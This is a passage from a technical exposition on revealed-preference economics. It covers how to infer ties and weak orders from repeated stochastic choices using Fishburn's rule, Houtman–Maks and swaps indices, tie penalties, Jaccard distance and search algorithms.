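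Under this rule, an option in a pair is acceptable if the person chooses it with probability at least λ/(1 + λ). This cut-off is one third at λ = 0.5 and one half at λ = 1. At λ = 1, a pair therefore ties only if the probabilities are exactly equal, which is Davidson and Marschak's definition of indifference. At a λ of about 0.82, a pair ties if each probability is between 0.45 and 0.55, the range discussed earlier, and these ties need not be transitive.

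Fishburn was after something else, according to Ok and Tserenjigmid (2023), in *Measuring Stochastic Rationality*. He wanted to know which choice probabilities produce sets that some utility function can explain at every value of λ. Balakrishnan and colleagues turned the construction into a method for inferring acceptable sets. They assume that an option the person never chooses is never acceptable, and then impose four axioms on the rule that converts probabilities into sets:

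- *Anonymity.* The acceptable set of a menu depends only on the choice probabilities in that menu.
- *Monotonicity across pairs.* If x is acceptable in one pair, and the person chooses z from another pair at least as often as x from the first, then z is acceptable too.
- *Continuity on pairs.* If both options in a pair are acceptable for every one of a sequence of choice probabilities, they are also acceptable at the limit of the sequence, provided that both still have a positive probability there.
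- *Independence of irrelevant alternatives.* Let y be the option chosen most often from a menu. If the ratio of x's probability to y's is the same in that menu as in the pair {x, y}, then x is acceptable in both menus or in neither.

Balakrishnan and colleagues prove that a rule satisfies all four axioms if and only if it is Fishburn's rule for some single value of λ. For pairs, the first three axioms are enough.

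The last axiom extends the rule to larger menus. Suppose a person chooses x 20% of the time and y, the favourite, 60% of the time from a large menu. From the pair {x, y}, the person chooses x 25% of the time and y 75%. In both menus the person chooses y three times as often as x, so the analyst has to treat x the same way in both.

This axiom is also the most open to doubt, because near-copies of an option upset the ratios. Suppose someone chooses an apple 20% of the time and a banana 80%. Adding a second, identical banana changes the probabilities to 20% for the apple and 40% for each banana. At λ = 0.4, the apple is unacceptable alongside one banana, because it would need 32%, but acceptable alongside two, because it then needs only 16%. The person's taste for apples hasn't changed, yet the inferred sets violate the weak axiom. Balakrishnan and colleagues acknowledge that duplicates affect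 the rule, but reply that most models of random choice have this weakness, so the analyst must decide carefully what counts as a separate option.

The axioms don't determine λ. Balakrishnan and colleagues leave the choice to the analyst and suggest a higher value where they expect many mistakes, for instance when people choose under time pressure or for low stakes. They also mention letting λ fall as menus grow, which would break the fourth axiom.

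A tempting shortcut is to pick whichever λ makes the person look most consistent. An example from *Measuring Stochastic Rationality*, retold here with fruit, shows the danger. The person takes the apple over the banana 80% of the time, the banana over the cherries two thirds of the time, and the cherries over the apple two thirds of the time. From all three, they take the apple and the cherries with probability 6/13 each and the banana with probability 1/13. The acceptable sets depend on λ:

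| λ | {a, b} | {b, c} | {a, c} | {a, b, c} | Weak order that fits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| up to 1/6 | {a, b} | {b, c} | {a, c} | {a, b, c} | total indifference |
| above 1/6, up to 1/4 | {a, b} | {b, c} | {a, c} | {a, c} | none |
| above 1/4, up to 1/2 | {a} | {b, c} | {a, c} | {a, c} | none |
| above 1/2 | {a} | {b} | {c} | {a, c} | none |

An analyst who looked for a value of λ that gave consistent results would choose 1/6 or less and report total indifference, even though the person takes the apple over the banana four times out of five. Ok and Tserenjigmid do not choose a λ. They ask at which values the sets are rational, and they count the third row as rational as well as the first because they allow preferences that leave some pairs unranked.

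### What changes when the showings are few

Fishburn's rule requires choice probabilities, which an experiment can only estimate from counts. If someone takes the apple once in three showings, the true probability could be one third, one half or one tenth. Balakrishnan and colleagues therefore use a statistical test that starts from the hypothesis that an option is acceptable. They reject that hypothesis only if the person chose the option too rarely for it to be plausible.

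For a pair, the test has three steps:

1. Fix λ and a significance level, usually 5%.
2. Suppose that the option's true probability is exactly λ/(1 + λ), the lowest that would make it acceptable. Using the binomial distribution, find the largest number w for which the chance of w choices or fewer in n showings is at most 5%.
3. Leave the option out of the acceptable set if the person chose it w times or fewer.

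If even zero choices would not be rare enough, w is 0, and the analyst leaves out only options the person never chose. The calculation assumes that showings are independent and that the probabilities stay the same.

With six or seven showings, w is 0 at every value of λ. One choice in six or seven is not enough evidence to rule out a probability of one half, so the analyst keeps any option that the person chose even once. With eight showings, a strict enough λ can exclude an option chosen only once. In the usual small experiment, the test is therefore the same as the simple merging rule and produces the same false ties.

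With 20 showings, which options the analyst keeps begins to depend on λ. The analyst keeps an option that the person chose three times if λ = 0.5 but drops it if λ = 0.7, and keeps an option chosen six times at any λ. With 50 showings and λ = 1, the analyst keeps an option chosen 19 times and drops one chosen 18 times. As the number of showings grows, the share of choices an option needs to be kept rises towards λ/(1 + λ).

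Balakrishnan and colleagues prove that, for a pair of options tested at the 5% level, there is at least a 90% chance that the inferred set includes every option Fishburn's rule would select if the true probabilities were known. This guarantee limits missed ties but not false ones, because the test keeps an option whenever there is too little evidence to exclude it.

For larger menus, the test compares an option's count with λ times the highest count among the others. Balakrishnan and colleagues illustrate it with data from a 1972 experiment by Amos Tversky. One participant chose among three lotteries, x, y and z, 30 times and took x twice, y 13 times and z 15 times. At λ = 0.6, x falls 7 short of the threshold of 0.6 × 15 = 9. To judge whether that is too far, they assume x is only just acceptable, with a probability 0.6 times z's, and rescale the three probabilities to add up to 1. This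 gives about 24% for x, 35% for y and 40% for z. A shortfall of 7 or more would then happen only 2.4% of the time, so they exclude x.

But the same participant took x from {x, z} in 7 showings out of 20, which is enough to make x acceptable there. So x is as good as z when only those two are available and worse when y is also available, which violates the weak axiom. Three of the experiment's eight participants violated the axiom at least once at this λ, in choices among lotteries, among college applicants or among patterns of dots.

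### Tversky's gambles

The best-known data on inconsistent choice come from an earlier experiment in which Tversky (1969, *Intransitivity of Preferences*) tried to produce cycles. The five gambles ran from a 7/24 chance of $5 to an 11/24 chance of $4, with each step adding 1/24 to the chance of winning and taking 25 cents off the prize. The prizes of neighbouring gambles differ more noticeably than the chances, so people might choose between neighbours by prize. The difference in chances between the first and last gambles is hard to overlook, so they might choose between those two by chance. A person who switched criteria like this would prefer each gamble to the next and the last to the first.

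Each of the eight participants chose 20 times between the two gambles in each of the ten pairs, with decoy choices in between, and had to pick one gamble each time. Tversky counted a gamble as preferred if the person chose it more than half the time, and found significant violations of weak stochastic transitivity in five of the eight participants. Economists have often cited this as evidence that people's preferences form cycles.

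Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, reject that inference. They imagine an adviser who lets a student offer two of three meeting places, A, B and C, and always takes the one closer to that day's classroom. The adviser teaches beside a different place on each of three days. The student sees the adviser take A over B, B over C, and C over A, each two thirds of the time, though the adviser's ranking is strict and transitive every day. Ok and Tserenjigmid find a similar pattern in real data, where four of the 26 people in the pooled sample described below violate weak stochastic transitivity yet choose as if drawing a utility function at random each time.

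Merging also gives the wrong result for the adviser. Each place is chosen at least once from every pair that contains it, so under the simple rule the adviser, who is never indifferent, counts as indifferent among all the places.

Balakrishnan and colleagues raise a different objection. Tversky reported how often people chose each gamble, and a cycle in those frequencies need not be a cycle in what people found acceptable. To test for a cycle in acceptability, they pooled Tversky's eight participants with 18 whom Regenwetter and colleagues had tested with the same design, and inferred acceptable sets for all 26. Since every menu was a pair, they could check consistency by testing whether some weak order generates all of each participant's ten sets.

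The share of people who pass falls as λ rises. To interpret this share, one can calculate how often two hypothetical people would pass the same test. The first is indifferent and tosses a fair coin for every choice. The second has a strict preference order but chooses against it 5% of the time in every pair.

| λ | Dropped if chosen at most | Real participants who pass | Coin-tosser passes | Strict chooser with slips passes |
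|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 times in 20 | 58% | almost always | 2% |
| 0.3 | 1 | 54% | almost always | 14% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 46% | 99.6% | 62% |
| 0.7 | 4 | 38% | 89% | 98% |
| 1 | 5 | 31% | 66% | 99.8% |

The strict chooser does badly at low λ because a few slips produce false ties, and a tie between the first and third options violates transitivity when the first is strictly preferred to the second and the second to the third. In most of the rare cases where this person passes at λ = 0, all five gambles are tied. At λ = 1 the coin-tosser does badly instead. The test classifies each pair correctly about 96% of the time, but it has to be right about all ten, because one false strict preference among nine ties is enough to break transitivity.

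Among the real participants, the pass rate fell as λ rose. It should have risen if most of them had clear rankings and occasionally slipped, whereas a fall is what we would expect from people who wavered on many pairs. But at λ = 1 the pass rate was also less than half the coin-tosser's, so indifference among all five gambles cannot explain the whole group either. This is perhaps unsurprising, since Tversky picked the gambles to provoke cycles.

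The choice of λ affects the results for individuals as well as for the group. Of the 14 people who violated weak stochastic transitivity, ten passed at λ = 0 and none at λ = 1. One participant passed at 0.3 and failed at 0.5, and another did the reverse. Balakrishnan and colleagues think λ = 1 is too strict for 20 showings, since an indifferent person may well break ties in a way that gives one option only 30% of the choices. This is reasonable, but a person who strictly prefers the other option and errs 30% of the time would produce the same split.

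### Planning the showings

An experimenter who can still design the study has better remedies than an analyst who only receives the data.

For pairs, 20 showings and a threshold of about five choices keep both errors near 1% or below, if slips are around 5% and people break ties evenly. Ten showings and a threshold of three do tolerably well. Showing each of the ten pairs from five options 20 times already takes 200 choices, before any larger menus are added. With only five showings, the analyst has to decide which error matters more, and should repeat the analysis under both the one-choice and the two-choice rule. Menus of three or four options need more showings than pairs. If the experimenter cannot run that many, it is safer to look for ties in the pairs and treat an option's absence from a larger menu's acceptable set as weak evidence.

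Other menus should come between two showings of the same menu, as Tversky's decoys did, because people remember their earlier choices. Suppose an indifferent person repeats the previous choice from memory half the time and tosses a coin otherwise. The chance that they choose the same option in all five showings, and so appear to have a strict preference, rises from 6% to 32%. Spreading the showings over weeks creates the opposite risk, since tastes may change in the meantime and an analyst who merges the choices will record the change as a tie. If the adviser's student had asked twice on the same day, the two answers would have agreed. Birnbaum (2021), in *Testing Transitivity of Preference in Individuals*, showed each problem 60 times, twice in each of 30 sessions. This design lets the analyst compare choices within a session, when tastes have had little time to change, with choices across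 sessions.

Keeping the order of choices in the data helps distinguish a tie from a change of mind. Five apples followed by five bananas gives the same set of chosen options as a mixed sequence, but a fair coin would produce exactly one switch in ten showings less than 2% of the time, so a change of mind is the more likely explanation. Dohmen and Gerasimou showed their menus in five rounds without feedback. The first and last rounds used the same fixed order for everyone, which makes early and late choices comparable, and the three in between used random orders. Varying where each option appears on the screen also helps, because an indifferent person who always takes the option on the left will appear to strictly prefer the apple if it is always there.

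Finally, the experimenter can measure slips directly by including pairs in which one option is plainly better, such as £5 against £4, or a lottery against another that gives a lower chance of every good prize. A choice of the worse option is almost certainly a slip. The experimenter needs many such pairs, because someone who makes no slip in 20 choices could still have a slip rate of up to 14%, at the 95% confidence level. Lowering that limit to 5% takes about 60 choices without a slip.

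The measured slip rate is probably a minimum, since people are more likely to err when two options are close. The analyst can still use it to judge which merging rule is defensible. At a slip rate of 1%, calling a tie whenever the choices differ across five showings creates a false tie in only 5% of strictly ranked pairs. At 10%, that rule creates a false tie in 41% of them, and even a rule that requires each option to be chosen at least twice creates one in 8%.

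## Scoring how well an ordering fits

Suppose a person makes 20 choices among x, y and z, five from each of four menus. The last column gives the acceptable set that the simple merging rule produces.

| Menu | Choices | Merged set |
|---|---|---|
| {x, y} | x three times, y twice | {x, y} |
| {y, z} | y five times | {y} |
| {x, z} | x four times, z once | {x, z} |
| {x, y, z} | x three times, y twice | {x, y} |

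Three orderings are plausible. The strict order x ≻ y ≻ z matches the majority choice in every menu. The ordering x ∼ y ≻ z attributes the switching between x and y to a tie and the single choice of z to a mistake. Total indifference attributes all the inconsistency to ties.

| Ordering | Choices contradicted, out of 20 (permissive standard) | Menus missed, out of 4 (exact standard) |
|---|---|---|
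| x ≻ y ≻ z | 5 | 3 |
| x ∼ y ≻ z | 1 | 1 |
| x ∼ y ∼ z | 0 | 2 |

The strict order contradicts all four choices of y over x and the one choice of z. On the merged sets, it matches only {y, z}. Total indifference contradicts no choice, but it misses {y, z} and {x, y, z} because it ranks z among the best options in both menus, and the person never chose z from either. The ordering with one tie, x ∼ y ≻ z, misses only {x, z}, while each of the other twelve weak orders misses at least two menus. Total indifference therefore fits best under the permissive standard, and x ∼ y ≻ z fits best under the exact standard.

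### The Houtman–Maks score

In 1985 Martijn Houtman and J. A. H. Maks proposed measuring inconsistency by the smallest number of observations an analyst has to drop before some ordering fits the rest. For single choices and strict orders, the *Houtman–Maks score* is

The Houtman–Maks index (HM) is the number of observations in which the person did not choose the highest-ranked option in the menu, under the strict order that makes this number smallest.

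In the example, the score is 5, and x ≻ y ≻ z achieves it. The next best strict order, y ≻ x ≻ z, requires dropping 7 choices. The calculation gives both a measure of inconsistency and the best-fitting ordering, or several orderings if they tie.

Some measures of inconsistency do not do this, such as a count of the pairs of choices that conflict under the weak axiom. Apesteguia and Ballester object in *A Measure of Rationality and Welfare* (2015) that such counts do not identify any preference. The counts can also exaggerate a small mistake. In the example, the single choice of z conflicts with all seven choices of x from menus that contain z, although dropping that observation removes all seven conflicts.

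To allow ties, the analyst searches over weak orders instead of strict ones and compares sets instead of single options:

A weak order ≽, which is a ranking that allows ties, fails to fit a menu when the menu's acceptable set differs from its set of ≽-best options. The Houtman–Maks (HM) index with ties is the smallest number of menus that any weak order fails to fit.

Dohmen and Gerasimou apply this version to their merged lottery choices. It gives a score of 1 in the example. The comparison has to be exact because, under the permissive standard, an ordering that ranks all options as equal would give everyone a score of 0.

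A score of 1 with ties and a score of 5 without them are on different scales, because merging changes the unit from a choice to a menu. The first score is out of 4 menus and the second is out of 20 choices. Merging also discards the frequencies. The person took x from {x, z} four times out of five, but the merged set would be the same if they had taken it three times out of five.

This makes the result fragile. Suppose the person had also chosen z once from {y, z}. The merged set for that pair would then be {y, z}. Total indifference would miss only {x, y, z}, while x ∼ y ≻ z would miss both pairs that contain z, so two stray choices out of 20 would make total indifference the better fit.

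### Counting the better options that a person passed up

Choosing the second-best option from a menu of ten adds as much to the Houtman–Maks score as choosing the worst. Apesteguia and Ballester's *swaps index* distinguishes these cases by counting how many available options rank above the chosen one. These are the options that would have to change places with it to make the choice optimal. If f(A, a) is the share of all observations in which the person faced menu A and chose a, the index is

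I = the minimum, over all strict orders ≻, of the sum of f(A, a) × (number of options in A that rank above a).

In the example, x ≻ y ≻ z again fits best, with 5 swaps in 20 observations, or 0.25 per observation. The number of swaps equals the Houtman–Maks score because the person passed up only one better option in each choice that contradicts the ordering. If they had taken z instead of y on one of the five showings of {x, y, z}, they would have passed up both x and y. The Houtman–Maks score would still be 5, but there would be 6 swaps.

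Apesteguia and Ballester trace the difference to one axiom. Choosing z from {x, y, z} when both other options are better combines two mistakes, choosing z over x and choosing z over y. The swaps index adds the penalties for the two mistakes, while the Houtman–Maks score counts only the larger penalty. Adding them can be justified if the aim is to measure how much worse off the choices left the person, although the index gives every better option the same weight, no matter how much better it is.

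Counting the better options that a person passes over also affects which ordering fits best. Suppose someone's true order is x ≻ y ≻ z. The person always chooses x from {x, y} and {x, z}, chooses y twice and z three times from {y, z}, and chooses x three times and y twice from {x, y, z}.

| Ordering | Observations to drop | Swaps |
|---|---|---|
| x ≻ y ≻ z | 5 | 5 |
| x ≻ z ≻ y | 4 | 6 |

The Houtman–Maks score selects the wrong order. Both orders rank x first, so the score counts the two choices of y from {x, y, z} as misses under either order, and the two orders' scores differ only on choices from {y, z}. The swaps index also uses the two choices of y from {x, y, z} as evidence that y is better than z.

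Apesteguia and Ballester prove that the true order minimizes the swaps index if, for every pair of options, the person chooses the better one at least as often as the worse one across all the menus that contain both. If the data also cover every menu, and the better option is chosen strictly more often in every pair, no other order does as well. The first condition holds for the choice probabilities in several standard models of error, including those that add independent random noise to each option's utility and those in which the person occasionally chooses the wrong option by accident. It can fail when people overlook options, because a good option that often goes unnoticed may be chosen less often than a worse one. It can also fail by chance in a short experiment.

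It is less clear how much this matters in practice. Apesteguia and Ballester computed both measures for 128 people aged 7, 11 or 21, who had chosen bundles of two goods from 11 menus in an experiment by William Harbaugh and colleagues. Seventy were perfectly consistent, and among the other 58 the rank correlation between the two measures was 0.97. Some people still ranked differently on the two measures. For example, one participant needed two observations dropped but five swaps, while another needed three of each. The correlation compares how inconsistent people are, but does not show how often the two measures recover the same preference ordering.

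### Why the swaps index assumes strict orders

The theorem assumes that the person has a true order without ties. Someone who is indifferent between x and y, and prefers both to z, might toss a coin whenever both are available. Over the five showings of {x, y} and the five of {x, y, z}, the tosses split evenly only about 25% of the time. Otherwise, the swaps index ranks first whichever option came up more often. The six choices of x and four of y in the example could easily have come from coin tosses.

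Simply letting the index range over weak orders does not help. If the analyst still counts only the options that are strictly better than the chosen one, total indifference scores

0 × 3 + 0 × 2 + 0 × 5 + … = 0,

because no option is strictly better than any other. The same is true of any data, and Apesteguia and Ballester say that unrestricted ties make the whole exercise vacuous.

They suggest allowing only weak orders that agree with a ranking known in advance, such as one that puts more of every good above less. Suppose z is a smaller helping of x. Every admissible ordering then has x ≻ z, which rules out total indifference. The best remaining ordering is x ∼ y ≻ z, with one swap.

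That is the desired answer, but the index would have given it too easily. If the person had chosen x every time from {x, y} and {x, y, z}, the orderings x ≻ y ≻ z and x ∼ y ≻ z would both have needed one swap. Ties still add no swaps where the known ranking doesn't compare the options, so the index cannot distinguish a strict preference for x over y from a tie.

### Uneven menu sizes

Dohmen and Gerasimou chose the Houtman–Maks score over the swaps index for another reason. Their lottery experiment had nine menus of two options, four of three and only two of four. A choice from a pair can add at most one swap to the index, but a choice from a menu of four can add up to three. With so many pairs, the swaps index may be lower than it would be if the menu sizes were equally common.

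The Houtman–Maks score has a milder form of the same problem, since someone choosing at random is more likely to pick the best of two options than the best of four. Against a fixed strict order, a random chooser misses the best of k options with probability (k − 1)/k and passes up (k − 1)/2 better options on average. Over 15 menus, five of each size, the expected totals are 9.6 misses and 15 swaps. Dohmen and Gerasimou's uneven mix lowers them to 8.7 misses (10% fewer) and 11.5 swaps (23% fewer).

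Neither effect is a problem when comparing people who faced the same menus. To compare experiments with different menus, an analyst can measure each participant's score against those of simulated choosers who pick at random from the same menus.

### Charging a penalty for ties

If ties carry no penalty, the ordering that ties every option scores best. The analyst can therefore penalize ties, most naturally in comparisons between pairs. Apesteguia and Ballester show that the swaps index depends only on how often the person chose each option when each other option was available. Each choice from a pair is then like a vote for ranking the chosen option above the other, and the analyst looks for the ordering that disagrees least with the votes.

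The mathematician John Kemeny proposed a distance between rankings in 1959 that allows ties. If two rankings order a pair of options in opposite ways, that pair adds 1 to the distance, and if only one of the rankings has the pair tied, it adds one half. The computer scientist Ronald Fagin and co-authors later replaced the half with an adjustable penalty p. niplav's method also gives a tie half the weight of a reversal. It represents preferences as arrows between options and counts the arrows that an analyst must add or remove. A tie is a pair of arrows in opposite directions, so turning a strict preference into a tie means adding one arrow, whereas reversing it means removing one and adding another.

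Now let a person choose n times from one pair and take the less popular option m times. Ranking the popular option strictly first contradicts m choices, so it costs m. Declaring a tie costs p for every choice, or pn in total. The tie is cheaper when

pn < m, or equivalently m/n > p.

A tie therefore fits better than a strict ranking only if the minority share exceeds the penalty. The minority share is at most one half, so under Kemeny's penalty of one half, a tie never fits better than a strict ranking, and it fits equally well only when the choices split evenly.

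Adding more options does not change this. Any group of tied options can instead be put in a strict order or in the reverse of that order. Every choice between two members of the group contradicts exactly one of the two orders, so their average penalty is one half per choice, the same as the tie's. At least one of them therefore fits the choices no worse than the tie does. Kemeny's distance works well for comparing two rankings that already contain ties, but it cannot establish ties from a list of single choices.

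A smaller penalty can. For the three pairs in the example, the costs are:

| Ordering | {x, y} | {y, z} | {x, z} | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x ≻ y ≻ z | 2 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| x ∼ y ≻ z | 5p | 0 | 1 | 1 + 5p |
| x ∼ y ∼ z | 5p | 5p | 5p | 15p |

The ordering x ∼ y ≻ z scores better than the strict order when 1 + 5p < 3, or p < 0.4, and better than total indifference when 1 + 5p < 15p, or p > 0.1. When p is between 0.1 and 0.4, it also scores better than all the other weak orders. At p = 0, total indifference has no penalty and again scores best.

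The lower limit is 0.1 because adding z to the tie between x and y affects two pairs. If x ties with both y and z, transitivity requires y and z to tie as well, even though the person chose y over z every time. Adding z therefore removes one contradiction but creates ten choices between tied options, five from each pair with z, so it improves the fit only if 10p is less than 1. Considered alone, {x, z} would be a tie at any penalty below 0.2, since z won one fifth of the choices from that pair.

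The menu {x, y, z} needs one more convention. Suppose the penalty for each choice is 1 for every option ranked above the chosen one and p for every option tied with it, which is the swaps count with a penalty for ties. Over all 20 choices, the total penalty is then 5 for the strict order, 1 + 10p for x ∼ y ≻ z and 25p for total indifference. The ordering x ∼ y ≻ z has the lowest penalty when p is between 1/15 and 0.4, a slightly wider range than before.

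The extra stray z that caused problems for the Houtman–Maks score with ties is also less of a problem with a penalty. If the person had taken z once from {y, z}, the totals over the three pairs would be 4 for the strict order, 2 + 5p for x ∼ y ≻ z and 15p for total indifference. The ordering x ∼ y ≻ z would still have the lowest total for p between 0.2 and 0.4.

#### Choosing the penalty

The penalty need not be arbitrary. Suppose the person takes the worse of two strictly ranked options with probability e, tosses a fair coin between tied options, and makes each choice independently. The strict ranking of a pair then gives the observed sequence of choices a probability of e^m × (1 − e)^(n − m), while a tie gives it a probability of (1/2)^n. Taking logarithms shows that the tie is the likelier explanation when m/n exceeds

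p = ln(2(1 − e)) / ln((1 − e)/e).

For choices from pairs, the ordering with the lowest total penalty under this p also makes the observed choices most probable.

| Slip rate e | Penalty p |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0.15 |
| 5% | 0.22 |
| 10% | 0.27 |
| 20% | 0.34 |

The penalty should be higher for people who slip more often, because slips can explain more of their minority choices. In the original example, x ∼ y ≻ z scores best at any slip rate from about 0.1% to 30%. With the extra stray choice of z, it still scores best at a slip rate of 5%, but total indifference scores best at 1%, because someone who slips that rarely would be unlikely to slip twice in 15 choices.

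When a pair is shown only five times, p = 0.22 means that two minority choices are enough for a tie but one is not, which matches the two-in-five threshold discussed earlier. The penalty has the advantage of applying to every pair at once and always yielding a transitive ordering. But the formula assumes one slip rate for all strictly ranked pairs, although people probably slip more between options that are close in value. It also assumes that people break ties evenly, although habit can stop them from doing so.

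### Partial credit for sets of choices

The Houtman–Maks score with ties also treats near misses like complete ones, because it gives no credit for an acceptable set that is partly right. Suppose an ordering ranks a and b as tied for best in {a, b, c}. A person who selects only a, one of the two best options, gets the same full miss as a person who selects only c.

The December 2024 version of *Eliciting and Distinguishing Between Weak and Incomplete Preferences*, which studies people who could select several gift-card pairs at once, calls this treatment counter-intuitively punitive. It replaces the yes-or-no comparison with a measure of how much two sets overlap, the *Jaccard distance*, named after the botanist Paul Jaccard. If C is the set that the person chose and B is the set of best options, the distance is

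J(C, B) = 1 − (number of options in both sets) / (number of options in at least one of them).

The Jaccard distance between two sets is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they have nothing in common. The *Jaccard–Houtman–Maks score* is the smallest total distance across all menus that any weak order can achieve. Since no menu can add more than 1, the score is never higher than the Houtman–Maks score with ties.

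In the case above, choosing {a} scores 1/2 and choosing {a, b} scores 0. In another example, the paper assigns a score of 1 to choosing {b, c}, but the formula gives 2/3 because b belongs to both sets, and only choosing {c} would score 1.

On the merged sets of the x, y, z example, the distances are:

| Menu | Merged set | x ≻ y ≻ z | x ∼ y ≻ z | x ∼ y ∼ z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {x, y} | {x, y} | 1/2 | 0 | 0 |
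| {y, z} | {y} | 0 | 0 | 1/2 |
| {x, z} | {x, z} | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| {x, y, z} | {x, y} | 1/2 | 0 | 1/3 |
| Total | | 3/2 | 1/2 | 5/6 |

The middle ordering again scores best, but its lead over total indifference shrinks from one menu to a third of a menu. Total indifference does relatively well in larger menus, where a merged set of two options out of three overlaps heavily with the whole menu.

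Under partial credit, total indifference can even fit best when it would not under the exact standard. Suppose the acceptable sets are {a, b, c} from the menu {a, b, c, d}, {d} from {a, d}, and both options from {a, b} and from {a, c}. The ordering a ∼ b ∼ c ≻ d misses only {a, d}, but completely, so it scores 1. Total indifference misses two menus, but its distances there are only 1/4 and 1/2, so it scores 3/4, lower than any other weak order. Yet the person never treated d as equal to anything, since they rejected it in one of the two menus that contained it and chose it alone in the other.

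The distance also treats two different discrepancies alike, assigning 1/2 to each. If only x is best and the person's set is {x, z}, the person has at some point chosen an inferior option. If x and y are both best and the set is {x}, the person has merely not chosen y. Treating them alike is reasonable when people can select every option they like, since leaving y out is then evidence about their preferences. It is less reasonable for merged choices, because an indifferent person may never happen to pick y in five showings. Counting such an omission as 1/2 instead of 1 helps, but not always enough to reveal the tie. In the earlier fruit example, where the exact standard could not separate a ∼ b ≻ c from b ≻ a ≻ c, each ordering still scores 1/2.

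Without merging or multiple selections, a tied ordering cannot beat every strict order on the Jaccard criterion. If an ordering ties t options for best in a menu and the person takes one of them, the distance is 1 − 1/t, which is also the chance of missing that choice when the analyst breaks the tie at random. A tied ordering's score is therefore the average score of the strict orders obtained by breaking its ties, and at least one of those must score as well or better. Over the 20 separate choices in the example, x ∼ y ≻ z scores 6, midway between 5 for x ≻ y ≻ z and 7 for y ≻ x ≻ z. *Eliciting and Distinguishing Between Weak and Incomplete Preferences* notes that, for single choices, the new criterion gives the same score as the original Houtman–Maks method with strict orders.

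An analyst who uses partial credit can check whether the result depends on it by also computing the yes-or-no score, as the gift-card study does for its main findings.

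## Finding the best-fitting orderings

After choosing a score, the analyst has to find the orderings that do best on it. When there are few options, a computer can try every possible ordering.

### How many orderings there are

Let W(n) be the number of weak orders of n options. If k options share first place, there are W(n − k) ways to rank the rest. With C(n, k) for the number of ways to pick k options out of n, and W(0) = 1, this gives

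W(n) = C(n, 1) × W(n − 1) + C(n, 2) × W(n − 2) + … + C(n, n) × W(0).

For three options, the sum is 3 × 3 + 3 × 1 + 1 × 1 = 13.

| Options | Strict orders | Weak orders |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 13 |
| 5 | 120 | 541 |
| 6 | 720 | 4,683 |
| 7 | 5,040 | 47,293 |
| 10 | 3,628,800 | 102,247,563 |

### Trying every ordering

For the Houtman–Maks score with ties, which counts the menus that an ordering misses, exhaustive search has four steps.

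1. List every weak order of the options.
2. For each weak order, work out the best options in every menu.
3. Count the menus in which these differ from the acceptable set.
4. Keep every weak order with the smallest count. These are the *minimizers*.

Take the fruit choices from earlier sections, where merging gave the acceptable sets {a, b} for the menu {a, b}, {a} for {a, c}, {b} for {b, c} and {b} for {a, b, c}. The search gives this result:

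| Menus missed | Weak orders |
|---|---|
| 1 | b ≻ a ≻ c; a ∼ b ≻ c |
| 2 | a ≻ b ≻ c; b ≻ c ≻ a; b ≻ a ∼ c |
| 3 | a ≻ c ≻ b; a ≻ b ∼ c; c ≻ a ∼ b; a ∼ b ∼ c |
| 4 | c ≻ a ≻ b; c ≻ b ≻ a; a ∼ c ≻ b; b ∼ c ≻ a |

The score is 1, and two orderings achieve it. A program that stopped at the first one it found would report either a strict preference for the banana or a tie, depending on which it tried first.

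The lottery experiment by Dohmen and Gerasimou had seven lotteries and 15 menus, so checking all 47,293 possible orderings against every menu takes about 709,000 comparisons per participant. The second step does not depend on anyone's choices, so the computer can do it once and reuse the results for every participant. Gerasimou did this with six pairs of gift cards and 50 menus, and the program made about 32 million comparisons for 138 participants in less than 12 seconds. The time grows in proportion to the number of participants but exponentially with the number of options.

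The search is still manageable with ten options. If the experiment uses all 45 pairs, it takes about 4.6 billion comparisons, or roughly five seconds at a billion per second. With 15 options and all 105 pairs, it would take about nine months at the same speed.

### Building the ordering from the top

A less wasteful method builds each ordering one rank at a time. Let R be the set of options that do not have a rank yet, and let T be the group that takes the next rank. This settles every menu that lies entirely within R and contains a member of T, because the best options in such a menu are the ones that belong to T. The number of these menus that the ordering misses depends only on R and T, and not on how the higher options were arranged. If f(R) is the smallest number of misses still to come when R remains, then f of the empty set is 0 and

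f(R) = the minimum, over all non-empty groups T in R, of (misses from placing T next) + f(R without T).

The computer solves this for small sets first and works up to the full set. To recover all the minimizers, it must store every T that achieves the minimum.

At each stage, an option already has a rank, belongs to T, or remains below T. There are therefore at most 3^n − 2^n combinations of R and T to check, where subtracting 2^n removes the cases in which T is empty. Ten options give at most 58,025 combinations, compared with 102 million weak orders. Fifteen options give about 14 million combinations, so the search takes a few seconds instead of nine months. The same method works for the Jaccard–Houtman–Maks score, since each menu's distance also depends only on which of its options are best.

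### The integer program

For larger problems, the analyst can describe the conditions that a solution must meet and leave the search to a general-purpose solver. An *integer program* does this with variables restricted to whole numbers, here 0 and 1. Two kinds of variable are enough:

- r(x, y) is 1 if x is at least as good as y, and 0 otherwise. There is one for each ordered pair of different options.
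- d(A) is 1 if the analyst drops menu A, and 0 otherwise.

The program minimizes the sum of all the d(A), subject to four sets of constraints:

1. *Completeness.* For every pair, r(x, y) + r(y, x) ≥ 1.
2. *Transitivity.* For any three options, r(x, y) + r(y, z) − r(x, z) ≤ 1.
3. *Acceptable options are best.* If x is in C(A) and y is another option in A, then r(x, y) ≥ 1 − d(A).
4. *Other options are not best.* If x is in C(A) and z is in A but not in C(A), then r(z, x) ≤ d(A).

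The last two sets of constraints force the ordering's best options in A to be exactly the acceptable ones when d(A) is 0, and have no effect when d(A) is 1. Without the fourth set, the program would apply the permissive standard, and total indifference would always solve it with no menus dropped. Replacing the inequality in the first set with r(x, y) + r(y, x) = 1 restricts the search to strict orders.

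In the fruit example, dropping {a, b, c} leaves three pairs. The pair {a, b} sets both r(a, b) and r(b, a) to 1, and the other two pairs put the cherries strictly below the apple and the banana, so the result is a ∼ b ≻ c. Dropping {a, b} instead leaves {a, b, c}, which requires the banana to be strictly best, and {a, c}, which puts the apple above the cherries, so the result is b ≻ a ≻ c.

With ten options, there are 45 pairs, 135 variables and 765 constraints of the first two kinds, which is small for an integer program. A solver usually starts by allowing fractional values, because this easier problem gives a lower bound on the score. It then fixes variables at 0 or 1, one at a time, and abandons any line of search whose lower bound is worse than the best score found so far.

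### Why no method is fast for every problem

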